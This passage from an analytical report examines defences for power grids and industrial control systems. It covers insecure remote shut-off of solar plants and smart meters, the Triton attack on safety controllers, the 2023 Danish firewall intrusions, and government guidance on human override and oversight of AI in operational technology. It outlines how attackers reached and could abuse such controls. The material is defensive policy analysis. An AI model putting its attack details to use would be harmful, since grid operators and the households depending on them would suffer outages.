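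The encrypted version probably failed to sell because a utility that bought it would pay for new receivers, while most of the benefit would go to everyone else on the European grid. Upgrading would also achieve little if neighbouring utilities kept their old receivers. A regulator can solve this problem by requiring every utility to upgrade.

Germany's replacement is a smart metering system with encrypted two-way communication. The rollout began in January 2025 and was due to take seven years, with the largest plants starting only in 2028. Bräunlein and Melette proposed starting with the large plants instead, because there are only a few hundred of them and hundreds of thousands of smaller ones, so a few hundred visits would remove a large part of the risk.

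EFR also sells the replacement. In April 2026 it delivered a municipal utility one of the first meter gateways certified under a European cybersecurity scheme, according to EFR's *The first EUCC-certified smart meter gateways are now available* (2026). But the company still offers the broadcast service alongside mobile and internet-based links (EFR, *Digital Grid Control Service Provider*). In June 2025 the regulator, Bundesnetzagentur (2025), defined which control functions in the energy sector are critical, which gives the authorities a basis for acting against risky components but does not by itself replace any receivers.

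More and more plants can be switched off remotely. According to pv magazine's *Matthias Karger, was passiert beim Redispatch und wie schütze ich meine Erträge?* (2026), all German solar installations above 2 kW are to become remotely controllable. The new links will be better protected than the broadcast, but far more homes will depend on that protection.

### An off switch in every home

Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria had already described this danger for electricity meters in *Who controls the off switch?* (2010). According to their post on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper (2010), Britain was then planning to replace 47 million meters with smart ones that suppliers could turn off remotely. Suppliers wanted this function mainly for customers who fell behind on their bills, because switching a household to prepayment by remote command would be much cheaper than the court orders and home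 visits it had required.

Anderson and Fuloria argued that an attacker who could tell millions of meters to disconnect could cut off the country's electricity even if utilities protected every power plant and substation. In the worst case, the attacker would also change the cryptographic keys, the secret values that a meter uses to check commands. The supplier's order to reconnect would then fail, and electricians would have to visit each home.

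They compared the problem to the control of nuclear weapons, where designers want a legitimate order to get through even after an attack has killed the people at the top. With meters, the command that must get through after an attack is the one that restores power. An emergency button in every home could restore it, but customers could also use the button to avoid paying. A safer option is for prepayment meters to offer a limited reserve, such as 20 kWh, which would power a household for a day or two.

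Delay is another possible safeguard. If a meter had to notify its owner 14 days before switching to prepayment, people would notice a mass attack through that function long before anyone lost power. A two-week delay is acceptable for debt collection, but a grid operator that is short of power needs to cut demand immediately. The meter therefore also needs a fast shut-off command for emergencies, and an attacker would use that instead.

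Measures that help suppliers recover from an attack can also help attackers. If every meter accepted commands from all six of Britain's large suppliers, another supplier could rescue the customers of one whose key had been stolen, but a thief with any one of the six keys could take over every meter. Anderson and Fuloria suggested requiring two suppliers, or a supplier and the regulator, to approve a takeover. The regulator's equipment could also limit takeovers to a few thousand a day. At 5,000 a day, though, rescuing a supplier's four million customers would take 800 days, so there would need to be a way to lift the limit in a real emergency, with stronger checks than for a normal takeover.

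They also considered a backup key, kept offline in a vault, that could override a stolen one. This helps against an outsider who has broken into the supplier's computers, but it may not help if the attacker works for the supplier and can get into the vault.

### Batteries and inverters on a few platforms

Britain's meters would have belonged to a regulated system, but private companies have since gained similar control over batteries by trading their output for many owners. Help Net Security reports that a small number of these companies and manufacturers each control hundreds of megawatts through internet platforms. An attacker can move power using the same login a company uses for trading, without forging a signal.

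The security company Centrii estimates that an attacker would need 400 batteries in Great Britain, about 29% of the fleet there, or 1,500 in Texas, 5.4% of the fleet. At the average size of a British unit, 400 would supply about 1.9 GW, slightly above the 1.8 GW limit for a sudden loss in Britain. The 1,500 Texan units supply only 1.5 GW, although the Texan grid can survive a larger loss than the British one. The Texan estimate therefore seems to assume that the batteries switch between discharging and charging, for a swing of 3 GW.

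The company's other figures are harder to accept. It suggests that 11 to 21 batteries of 2 MW could destabilise a regional grid, but it extrapolated this from someone else's study and does not reconcile it with its estimate for Texas. It puts the damage from a successful attack at £2–10 billion in Britain and $12–65 billion in Texas. It also puts the probability of at least one attack affecting a million people by 2031 at 92.1%, falling to 61.4% if operators had to meet a security standard and hold quarterly drills. These numbers come from Centrii's own model, which assumes how often attackers succeed and how quickly they improve. Help Net Security points out that the results reflect these assumptions at least as much as they reflect the grid.

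The concentration of control does not depend on that model. If four platforms each controlled a hypothetical 500 MW, an attacker would need to break into all four to move 2 GW, however many hundreds of batteries were involved. Regulators could therefore learn more from a list of who can command the most megawatts than from a count of devices. Control-room staff could also use the list to find whom to call, because the records of which commands reached the batteries belong to the platforms and manufacturers.

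Manufacturers can have the same reach through the inverters they sell, and they may stop supporting the equipment long before it stops working. In July 2026, the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker association, published a vulnerability in solar inverters made by Hoymiles. According to pv magazine's *Hoymiles issues response after security vulnerability identified in older microinverters* (2026), the company promised an update for late August, although it had discontinued the series in August 2023. Many rooftop systems run for decades and need someone willing to write updates throughout that time.

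The European Commission has focused on where the equipment comes from. DW's *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (2026) reports that in 2026 the Commission moved to block EU funding for Chinese-made solar technology but left existing systems in place. Buying from another country removes one government's possible influence over the manufacturer, but a stolen login to a European platform would be just as useful to an attacker if it controlled as many megawatts.

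### A key left in the program position

In 2017, attackers targeted a different kind of override, the safety instrumented system at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The system used controllers separate from those that ran the process to detect dangerous conditions, such as excessive pressure, and shut the process down automatically. The attackers tried to reprogram these safety controllers with malware known as Triton or Trisis.

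The controllers, made by Schneider Electric, have a physical key switch. In the "run" position the controller carries out its program, and in the "program" position engineers can change it. According to Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported*, the owner had allegedly left the equipment in the program position, and the run position would have prevented the reprogramming. Schneider's specialists likewise said in Dark Reading's *Schneider Electric* that the attackers needed access to the safety network, control of a workstation on it, and a controller set to "program".

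The specialists also said that the malware, once installed, would wait for instructions and could stop the safety controller from working at a moment the attackers chose. An accident in the process would then have gone unchecked, much as a short circuit in Kyiv might have if the attack on the protection relays had worked. But the attackers made a mistake, and the safety system detected a fault and shut the plant down safely.

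That shutdown stopped production but protected people, because stopping is the safe state for most petrochemical processes. Engineers cannot simply apply that rule to solar farms, because shutdowns that are safe individually can endanger the grid when many happen at once, as can batteries that all switch to their fallback together.

A key switch costs little, but it protects the controller only if people return it to the right position. Engineers who change programs often may leave the key in the program position for convenience, and nothing goes wrong for years. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security therefore advised plants to display an alarm whenever the switch is in that position, and to remove the key and lock it away.

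Keeping the key in the run position, the correct setting, does not block every attack. Dragos' *Ethernet Vulnerabilities in Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS)* reports defects in the modules that connect these controllers to a network, which an attacker could exploit even with the key in that position. The attacker could make the safety system unavailable or prepare a later change to its program. The key protects the controller's program, but the module is a separate small computer with its own software.

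### What each safeguard costs in an emergency

Suppose a German operator has to remove 4 GW of solar power on a sunny holiday, when demand is low. With no safeguards, a broadcast could do it in seconds. The table compares how long the same reduction would take with each safeguard, using invented limits:

| Safeguard | Time to remove 4 GW | What it does against an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated commands | Seconds | Blocks forged commands |
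| At most 1 GW every 5 minutes, enforced by the sender | 15 minutes | Slows an intruder in the sender's system |
| Random delay of up to 10 minutes in each receiver | 10 minutes, with half gone after 5 | Slows forged and stolen commands alike |
| Receivers refuse to disconnect plants below 49.9 Hz | Seconds, or never if the frequency is low | Limits how far an attack can push the frequency |
| Physical key for reprogramming | Seconds | Blocks remote changes to a device's program |
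| Approval by two people | Seconds plus the time to reach the second person | Blocks one dishonest employee or one stolen account |

Authentication is the obvious first step because it hardly slows an emergency command. It also works on a one-way channel, since a receiver can check a digital signature without replying. The receiver must also reject old commands, or an attacker could record a genuine one and resend it later. Most of the cost comes from replacing or updating over a million devices and managing their keys for decades. A mistake with the keys could leave an operator unable to command its own plants when it needed to.

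The damage an intruder can do depends on who holds the signing keys. If EFR signed every command, someone who took over EFR's systems could sign any command. If each utility signed its own commands before sending them to EFR, the same intruder could block or delay them but could not forge new ones. An intruder inside a utility could still switch off that utility's plants, but those make up a much smaller share of the 60 GW.

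A limit on the size of each command has a similar weakness when the sender enforces it. A receiver that gets a forged broadcast cannot detect how many others are acting on the same command. A random delay is more robust because it is built into the receivers. The delay would not affect the response to sudden frequency drops that relays and inverters handle automatically, but it could matter for an overloaded line. If the line will disconnect in 15 minutes, a 10-minute delay leaves the operator at most five minutes to decide.

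Local refusal works much better with a delay. An attacker might order 6 GW of plants to disconnect while the frequency is normal. Without a delay, every receiver acts before the frequency has moved, so none refuses. If delays spread the disconnections over 10 minutes, the grid loses 600 MW a minute. After three minutes it has lost 1.8 GW, the frequency is near 49.9 Hz, and the remaining receivers start to refuse. As reserves restore the frequency, more plants will disconnect, but only about as fast as the reserves can replace them.

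Refusing a shut-off command can cause harm that extra time would not prevent. An operator may need to switch off a wind farm to relieve an overloaded line while the grid as a whole is short of power. A receiver that checks only frequency would reject this legitimate command, and the line might fail. Engineers could exempt a small number of plants near weak lines from the check, or give those plants a separate two-way link that lets an operator override a refusal.

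The key switch delays repairs but not shut-offs, since the safety function runs normally in the run position. If a manufacturer has to correct a flaw in 600 controllers and a technician can visit six sites a day, the work takes 100 working days, and some controllers keep the flaw until the end. That delay is probably acceptable for a safety controller, whose program should rarely change, but hardly for a million household devices.

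Approval by two people is the hardest safeguard to fit into an emergency. If the second person answers within five minutes nine times in ten, one command in ten will come too late for an overload that operators have five minutes to relieve. Two approvals also add little protection if the same intruder controls both people's computers. The safeguard is better suited to rare and far-reaching actions, such as changing keys or taking over another supplier's meters, for which an hour's delay does no harm.

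Operators can give some approvals in advance. A surplus of solar power on a holiday is predictable, so two people could agree in the morning to raise the limit from 1 GW to 4 GW between 11 a.m. and 3 p.m. The operator on duty could then send the command alone and without delay. An attacker who struck during those four hours could also use the higher limit, but for the rest of the day a stolen account could remove only 1 GW at a time.

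## Government rules and guidance on isolation, manual operation and AI

Utilities mostly decide themselves how quickly an override must work and what should replace the software. Governments now advise them on both, and in a few cases utilities must follow legal requirements. The advice is recent and deals directly with AI and long periods of isolation. The binding rules for grids are mostly older and are better suited to the loss of a control centre than to an intruder who is using one.

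### Advice on AI in operational technology

The main government advice on AI in operational technology (OT) is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with the Australian Signals Directorate, two other US agencies and the cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. It covers every industry that uses OT, and following it is voluntary.

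The agencies write that "humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning the protection of people and property from physical harm. They advise utilities to agree with suppliers in advance on who is responsible for what. Because suppliers now build AI into some control devices, the agencies also want contracts to specify when AI features can be disabled and to give the operator control over disabling them. Without such a clause, a utility could be responsible for software it had no practical way to turn off.

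The guidance recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. Language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, because they can invent plausible but false information. If AI only recommends actions, operators can review them through their existing procedure for making changes. If it alters control logic, the utility should require a person to step in under certain conditions, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold.

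The word "limit" allows exceptions, and grids need some because a sudden loss of generation can leave only about three seconds to respond. The agencies acknowledge that problems with active AI can escalate before operators notice them, but they don't say how to decide which functions are too fast for a person.

Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies advise utilities to set thresholds for reverting, and to include in their safety and incident plans instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI. This advice resembles the Simplex architecture but lacks its rule about timing, so a utility could follow the advice and still set a threshold that starts the fallback too late.

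The agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI may erode the manual skills staff need when it fails. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence from control rooms. They recommend training people to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate voltage reading, a machine's vibration or their own senses. This is good protection against false data injection because an intruder on the network cannot change how a transformer sounds to someone standing next to it, though listening for faults requires staff on site.

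### Operating alone for weeks or months

Some AI tools need a connection to their supplier's servers, so a utility may lose them when it isolates its control network. CISA and its partners advise utilities to ask whether a product can work without that connection. Many other systems have similar dependencies, and two government programmes, both called CI Fortify, ask utilities to identify these dependencies in advance.

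The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) recommends that operators of critical infrastructure be able to isolate their vital OT for three months while maintaining critical services. They should also be able to rebuild it completely, using tested copies of software and settings kept offline. Staff at the Polish heating plant recovered in much the same way, by reloading saved programs.

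CISA released its own version, also advisory, on 5 May 2026. According to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*, operators should assume that telecommunications, internet connections and suppliers may be unreliable, and that attackers may already have some access to OT. Cybersecurity Dive quotes CISA as asking for plans to operate safely in isolation "for weeks to months". ComplexDiscovery's *CISA's CI Fortify Rewrites the Disconnection Playbook for Critical Infrastructure* describes the guidance as starting from a geopolitical conflict in which outside help might be unavailable to everyone at once.

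According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*, operators should identify critical customers, such as military sites and lifeline services, and set a target for serving them. They do not have to keep everything running. A utility that has to guarantee 50 MW to hospitals and water pumps can plan around a few substations, while preserving normal service would require nearly all of them.

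CISA expects automation inside the OT network to keep running during isolation, and wants operators to practise "the transition to manual in case isolation fails". According to *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, CISA wants drills and tabletop exercises as well as written plans. Even successful isolation immediately creates some manual work, because people have to replace every automated data exchange that used to cross the network boundary.

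### What stops working

In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and partners in other countries published detailed advice on how to isolate OT. The advice lists connections that utilities may overlook, including mobile and satellite links and suppliers' emergency access. The backup link that attackers used in Poland would have belonged on such a list.

The most visible loss is remote help from suppliers. An engineer who normally logs in from another city has to travel to the site. The Directorate expects operators to compete for specialists, fuel and other supplies in a national crisis, so it recommends that they check which contracts promise priority support.

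Isolation can cause licence failures that a short test would miss. Crowell & Moring report that CISA asks operators to identify recovery procedures that depend on licensing servers, which confirm that a customer may use a program. Suppose a control program checks its licence every 30 days and stops if it gets no answer. A weekend isolation test would probably miss the problem, but the program would fail within the first month of real isolation. Clocks can also drift during isolation. The Directorate notes that OT often takes its time from office or internet sources. A clock that gains half a second a day would be 45 seconds fast after 90 days, enough to make records from different substations hard to compare. The error could also cause logins to fail, as in one of the written scenarios for cyber-defence agents.

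OT may also share logins, data storage and backups with the office network. If the server that checks passwords is on the office network, isolating the control system could lock operators out of it. The Directorate therefore advises utilities to build independent versions of these services inside OT before they need to isolate it.

Outside data is easier to replace, at least for a while. Dispatchers can agree exchange schedules with neighbouring grids by telephone and enter them by hand. Demand forecasts are less accurate without fresh weather data, so the utility may have to keep more plants in reserve. Some data can still flow through a data diode, a device that lets information travel in only one direction, but the Directorate warns that a badly installed one can disrupt operations.

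Remote sites are the hardest part of a grid to isolate. A substation 200 km from the control room needs some communication link, and many utilities rent links from telephone companies. The Directorate concedes that complete physical isolation may be impossible for such utilities. It advises them to treat the rented link as potentially hostile and to encrypt the traffic with a separate device at each end. Encryption prevents an outsider from reading or changing commands, but if the telephone company's network fails, the utility still has to send people to substations.

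Isolation also creates new security risks. Systems miss software updates, and outside specialists can no longer watch for intruders. Staff will carry files in on memory sticks, which may be infected, and the computers that check the sticks may be out of date. After three months, an isolated network could be better protected from remote attackers but easier to infect from inside.

### Isolating in steps

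Utilities can avoid many of these losses by cutting connections gradually. The Directorate gives an example plan for a fictitious transmission company. The last column shows what each step would probably cost it:

| Step | What the company cuts | Probable loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access to OT for remote workers | Engineers have to travel to company premises |
| 2 | Remote access from within company premises | Engineers have to work at OT consoles |
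| 3 | All links between OT and other networks | Automatic forecasts, market data and shared office services |
| 4 | Lower-priority links to other OT networks | Some data from other sites or companies |
| 5 | All remaining links | Automatic data exchange with neighbours and the system operator |

The Directorate wants companies to decide in advance what will trigger each step, but it lets them choose the triggers. Companies can use the threshold rule to set them. Suppose step 1 causes a loss of 1 unit if it is needless and avoids a loss of 500 if it is justified. The company should then take it if the probability that it is justified is above 1/501, or about 0.2%. If continuing to step 3 risks a further loss of 10 units and could avoid a further 500, the threshold is about 2%. If complete isolation risks another 200 and could avoid another 500, the threshold is about 29%.

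With these invented costs, the single alarm in the earlier example, which had a 0.9% chance of being genuine, would justify only step 1. Two independent alarms, with a 47% chance, would justify complete isolation. A company with only one switch for everything would have to either overreact to the first alarm or not react at all.

The Directorate also recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems, since testing only one can miss its dependence on others. It advises keeping the plan on paper, because an attacker may have disabled the computer that holds it. After isolation, staff should keep checking that nobody has reconnected the networks, by mistake or on purpose.

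### Denmark, May 2023

Danish energy companies had to isolate at short notice in May 2023, after attackers compromised 22 of them in a few days. The figures come from SektorCERT, a non-profit that monitors the networks of about 300 Danish infrastructure companies. Industrial Cyber's *SektorCERT reports cyber attack against Danish critical infrastructure* quotes SektorCERT's report at length.

The attackers entered through a flaw in firewalls that many of the companies used to protect their control systems. The manufacturer had announced the flaw on 25 April, and SektorCERT had urged its members on 1 May to install the update. Some companies had skipped updates because of the cost, according to CircleID's *Denmark Encounters Largest Cyber Attack on Its Critical Infrastructure to Date* (2023).

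On 11 May the attackers targeted 16 companies at the same time, so no victim could warn the others. They took over the firewalls of 11 but at first collected only settings and usernames, which gave the defenders time. SektorCERT's sensors detected the intrusion, and its staff worked through the night with the companies and their suppliers to secure all 11. A second wave began on 22 May.

Several companies went into what SektorCERT called "island mode". The Record's *Nearly two dozen Danish energy companies hacked through firewall bug in May* and Forescout's *Clearing the Fog of War* (2024) describe this as operating apart from the electricity grid, while CircleID describes it as disconnecting from the internet. CircleID's description is much more likely, because leaving the electricity grid would not remove an intruder from a firewall, and The Record itself describes one company that cut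 its internet connection as it went into "island operation".

The public noticed nothing, so these companies evidently could isolate without interrupting service. However, The Record reports a loss of visibility at three remote locations, which staff then had to run manually. The attack, rather than the isolation, may have caused this loss, but isolation would have the same effect wherever a site's data travels over the internet. Staff can manage three sites this way for a few days. The Danish case therefore shows that brief isolation can work, but it is weak evidence that a utility could stay isolated for three months.

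The companies also isolated themselves without knowing who was attacking them. SektorCERT saw possible signs of Sandworm, the Russian state group, but said it could neither confirm nor rule out the group's involvement. Forescout, a security company, later called the connection "very thin". It had recorded similar attacks on its decoy devices on 24–26 May, and concluded that criminals were probably attacking every vulnerable firewall they could find. It considered the first wave more sophisticated and did not rule out that the attackers were specifically interested in infrastructure.

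Isolation was reasonable under either explanation, because someone else controlled the firewall. The explanation matters more when deciding how soon to reconnect. A company that has found ordinary criminal software on one firewall might clean it and reconnect within days. If a state intruder has had time to explore the control network, the company needs to inspect much more equipment first.

### Binding standards in North America

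Companies that run the main North American grids must follow NERC's reliability standards and can be fined for breaking them. Under one standard, EOP-008, a transmission operator or balancing authority (the organisation that keeps supply and demand matched in an area) must have a plan for continuing its work elsewhere if it loses its control centre. The backup must be fully running within two hours and must not depend on the primary centre. The company must test the plan every year and run from the backup for at least two continuous hours.

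This is the clearest time limit for a fallback in any of the rules, but it suits a fire or a flood better than an attack. The 2015 attack in Ukraine took about an hour, so a company that needed the full two hours would have finished moving to its backup centre after the damage was done. Moving may not help at all if both centres run the same software and copy data from each other, because the attacker's changes could reach the backup before the operators do.

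NERC sets a tighter limit for some problems on the grid itself. When power flows or voltages could cause a failure across a wide area, operators must correct them within a set time of no more than 30 minutes. The limit applies whatever the cause, including a cyberattack. But it depends on the grid's actual condition, so a company whose measurements have been falsified might not know that the time had started.

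Another standard, CIP-005, requires companies to be able to detect and disable suppliers' remote connections to their more important control systems. A similar duty for less important systems, in CIP-003, took effect in April 2026. These rules make one form of isolation compulsory but don't set a time for disconnecting, so a method that takes an hour could comply.

The standards do little to preserve manual skills. Companies must give field staff who have special switching tasks during the restoration of a collapsed grid at least two hours of restoration training every two years. Two hours is enough to review a procedure, but hardly enough to prepare someone to run a substation by hand for weeks.

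### A US law on analog and manual backups

Congress took up manual control more directly after Ukraine drew attention to it by restoring power by hand in 2015. In December 2019 it passed the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act as part of the annual defence act. The law created a two-year pilot programme in the national laboratories. The laboratories were to work with volunteer companies to find weaknesses and evaluate protections, including analog and physical controls, for the most critical systems. The law gave no agency power to make utilities install these protections.

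The law also called for a national strategy, which the Department of Energy published in June 2022 as the *National Cyber-Informed Engineering Strategy*. Cyber-informed engineering means designing equipment so that a successful intruder can do less physical harm. For example, an engineer might back up a digital relay with an electromechanical one. The electromechanical relay has no software to alter, so it could still open a breaker if an attacker disabled the digital relay, as attackers tried to do in Kyiv in 2016. However, the utility has to set the electromechanical relay on site, find spare parts for it and keep someone who knows how it works.

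Idaho National Laboratory followed in 2023 with an implementation guide, which gives engineers questions to ask at each stage of a project. The strategy and guide are useful for new equipment, which engineers can design with a manual fallback from the start. Neither includes test results showing how long a modern utility could run on analog or manual controls, which is the obvious thing to measure given the law's original interest in such backups.

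### The European Union's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, notice malfunctions and disregard or reverse their output. People must also be able to stop the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

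Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve each action in a power grid. Oversight has to match the risks, the setting and the system's autonomy, so it can be enough for a person to monitor the system and step in when needed. The article also covers stopping the system in a safe state, which is difficult for a grid because stopping many batteries or solar farms at once can itself cause an outage. Engineers have to work out what a safe stop means in each case.

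In electricity supply, the duty applies to AI used as a safety component. The Act's introductory text describes such components as directly protecting infrastructure, people or property, without being necessary for the system to function. A learned program that disconnects customers to prevent a collapse would probably qualify, but a demand forecast probably would not. An assistant such as GridOptions is a harder case, because it helps prevent overloads but only advises. Components used solely for cybersecurity do not count, so a security agent could fall outside the rule even if it mistakenly locked operators out of their accounts.

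The duty was originally due to start in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The December 2027 date applies to electricity. Systems already in service when the duty begins are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must eventually comply. A grid company could therefore install a learned controller in 2027 and run it for years without meeting Article 14.

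### Speed, tests and autonomous action

None of these texts requires an override to work before the attack causes harm:

| Text | Force | Time limit for the override | Tests | Action without a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI principles from CISA and partners | Advice | None | Tests of the AI system, including staged attacks | Discouraged for active control |
| Isolation guide from the Australian Signals Directorate | Advice | None | Regular isolation of all vital systems | Not addressed |
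| NERC, loss of a control centre | Binding | Two hours | Yearly, with a simulated loss | Not addressed |
| NERC, suppliers' remote access | Binding | None | No timed test | Not addressed |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding from December 2027 | None | Tests of the system before sale, under another article | Allowed with suitable oversight |

A single override deadline would not suit every case, because two minutes would be fast enough for the ten-minute attack on AGC but far too slow for a sudden loss of generation. A regulator could instead require each utility to estimate the time to harm for every important automated function, then show in a drill that its override is faster. Where no person could be fast enough, the utility would have to provide an automatic fallback.

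The larger gap is in testing how operators perform during an attack. NERC requires companies to test their cyber incident response plans at least every 15 months, but a tabletop discussion is enough. The staged attacks that CISA advises test the AI, not the people who would have to replace it. The experiment suggested earlier for AI assistants, with falsified measurements on a training simulator, could be a more demanding drill if it also disabled one of the operators' usual communication links and recorded whether the fallback worked.

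Regulators already accept autonomous action in conventional equipment. NERC requires programmes that automatically disconnect customers when frequency falls too far, at thresholds engineers have studied beforehand. A machine-learning program that chose which customers to disconnect would be harder to approve in this way, because engineers could not list in advance everything it might do. None of the texts specifies what evidence would be enough for approval.

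### Who pays for the fallback

Utilities can object that binding duties of this kind require too much money and too many people, and the agencies partly accept both objections. The Australian Signals Directorate admits that operators may at first struggle to isolate completely, partly because of staffing. In the earlier example of 50 substations, covering 150 shifts a day would take 210 people, each working five shifts a week, for up to three months. Few companies could justify employing them for an emergency that may never happen.

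The utility needs far fewer workers if it concentrates on critical customers. If ten substations are enough to supply them, it needs 42 workers, some of whom could be retired staff or people from other departments who train a few days a year. NERC also lets transmission operators and balancing authorities contract for backup control instead of building a second centre, so small companies can share backup control.

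Another objection is that utilities lack the information to plan at all. James Winebrenner of Elisity, which sells software for dividing up networks, says in an article on longform.social that most operators cannot list the third parties they depend on. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the Polish plant's unnoticed connection to a wind farm is an example of the problem he describes. The problem is also a reason to start with the inventory, since every isolation plan depends on it and making one costs far less than hiring 210 workers.

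The Directorate argues that preparing to run in isolation is useful even without an attack, because it also helps a utility cope with storms and accidents. This is probably true of trained staff, spare equipment and offline copies of software, but less so of new communication lines built only to separate OT from other traffic, which may bring little benefit unless there is an attack.

Voluntary advice also doesn't change the incentive that probably kept German utilities from buying encrypted receivers. The Danish companies that skipped updates to save money may have faced the same incentive. A binding duty would change it, but where regulators set electricity prices, they would have to let utilities charge customers for staff and equipment that stand idle in most years.
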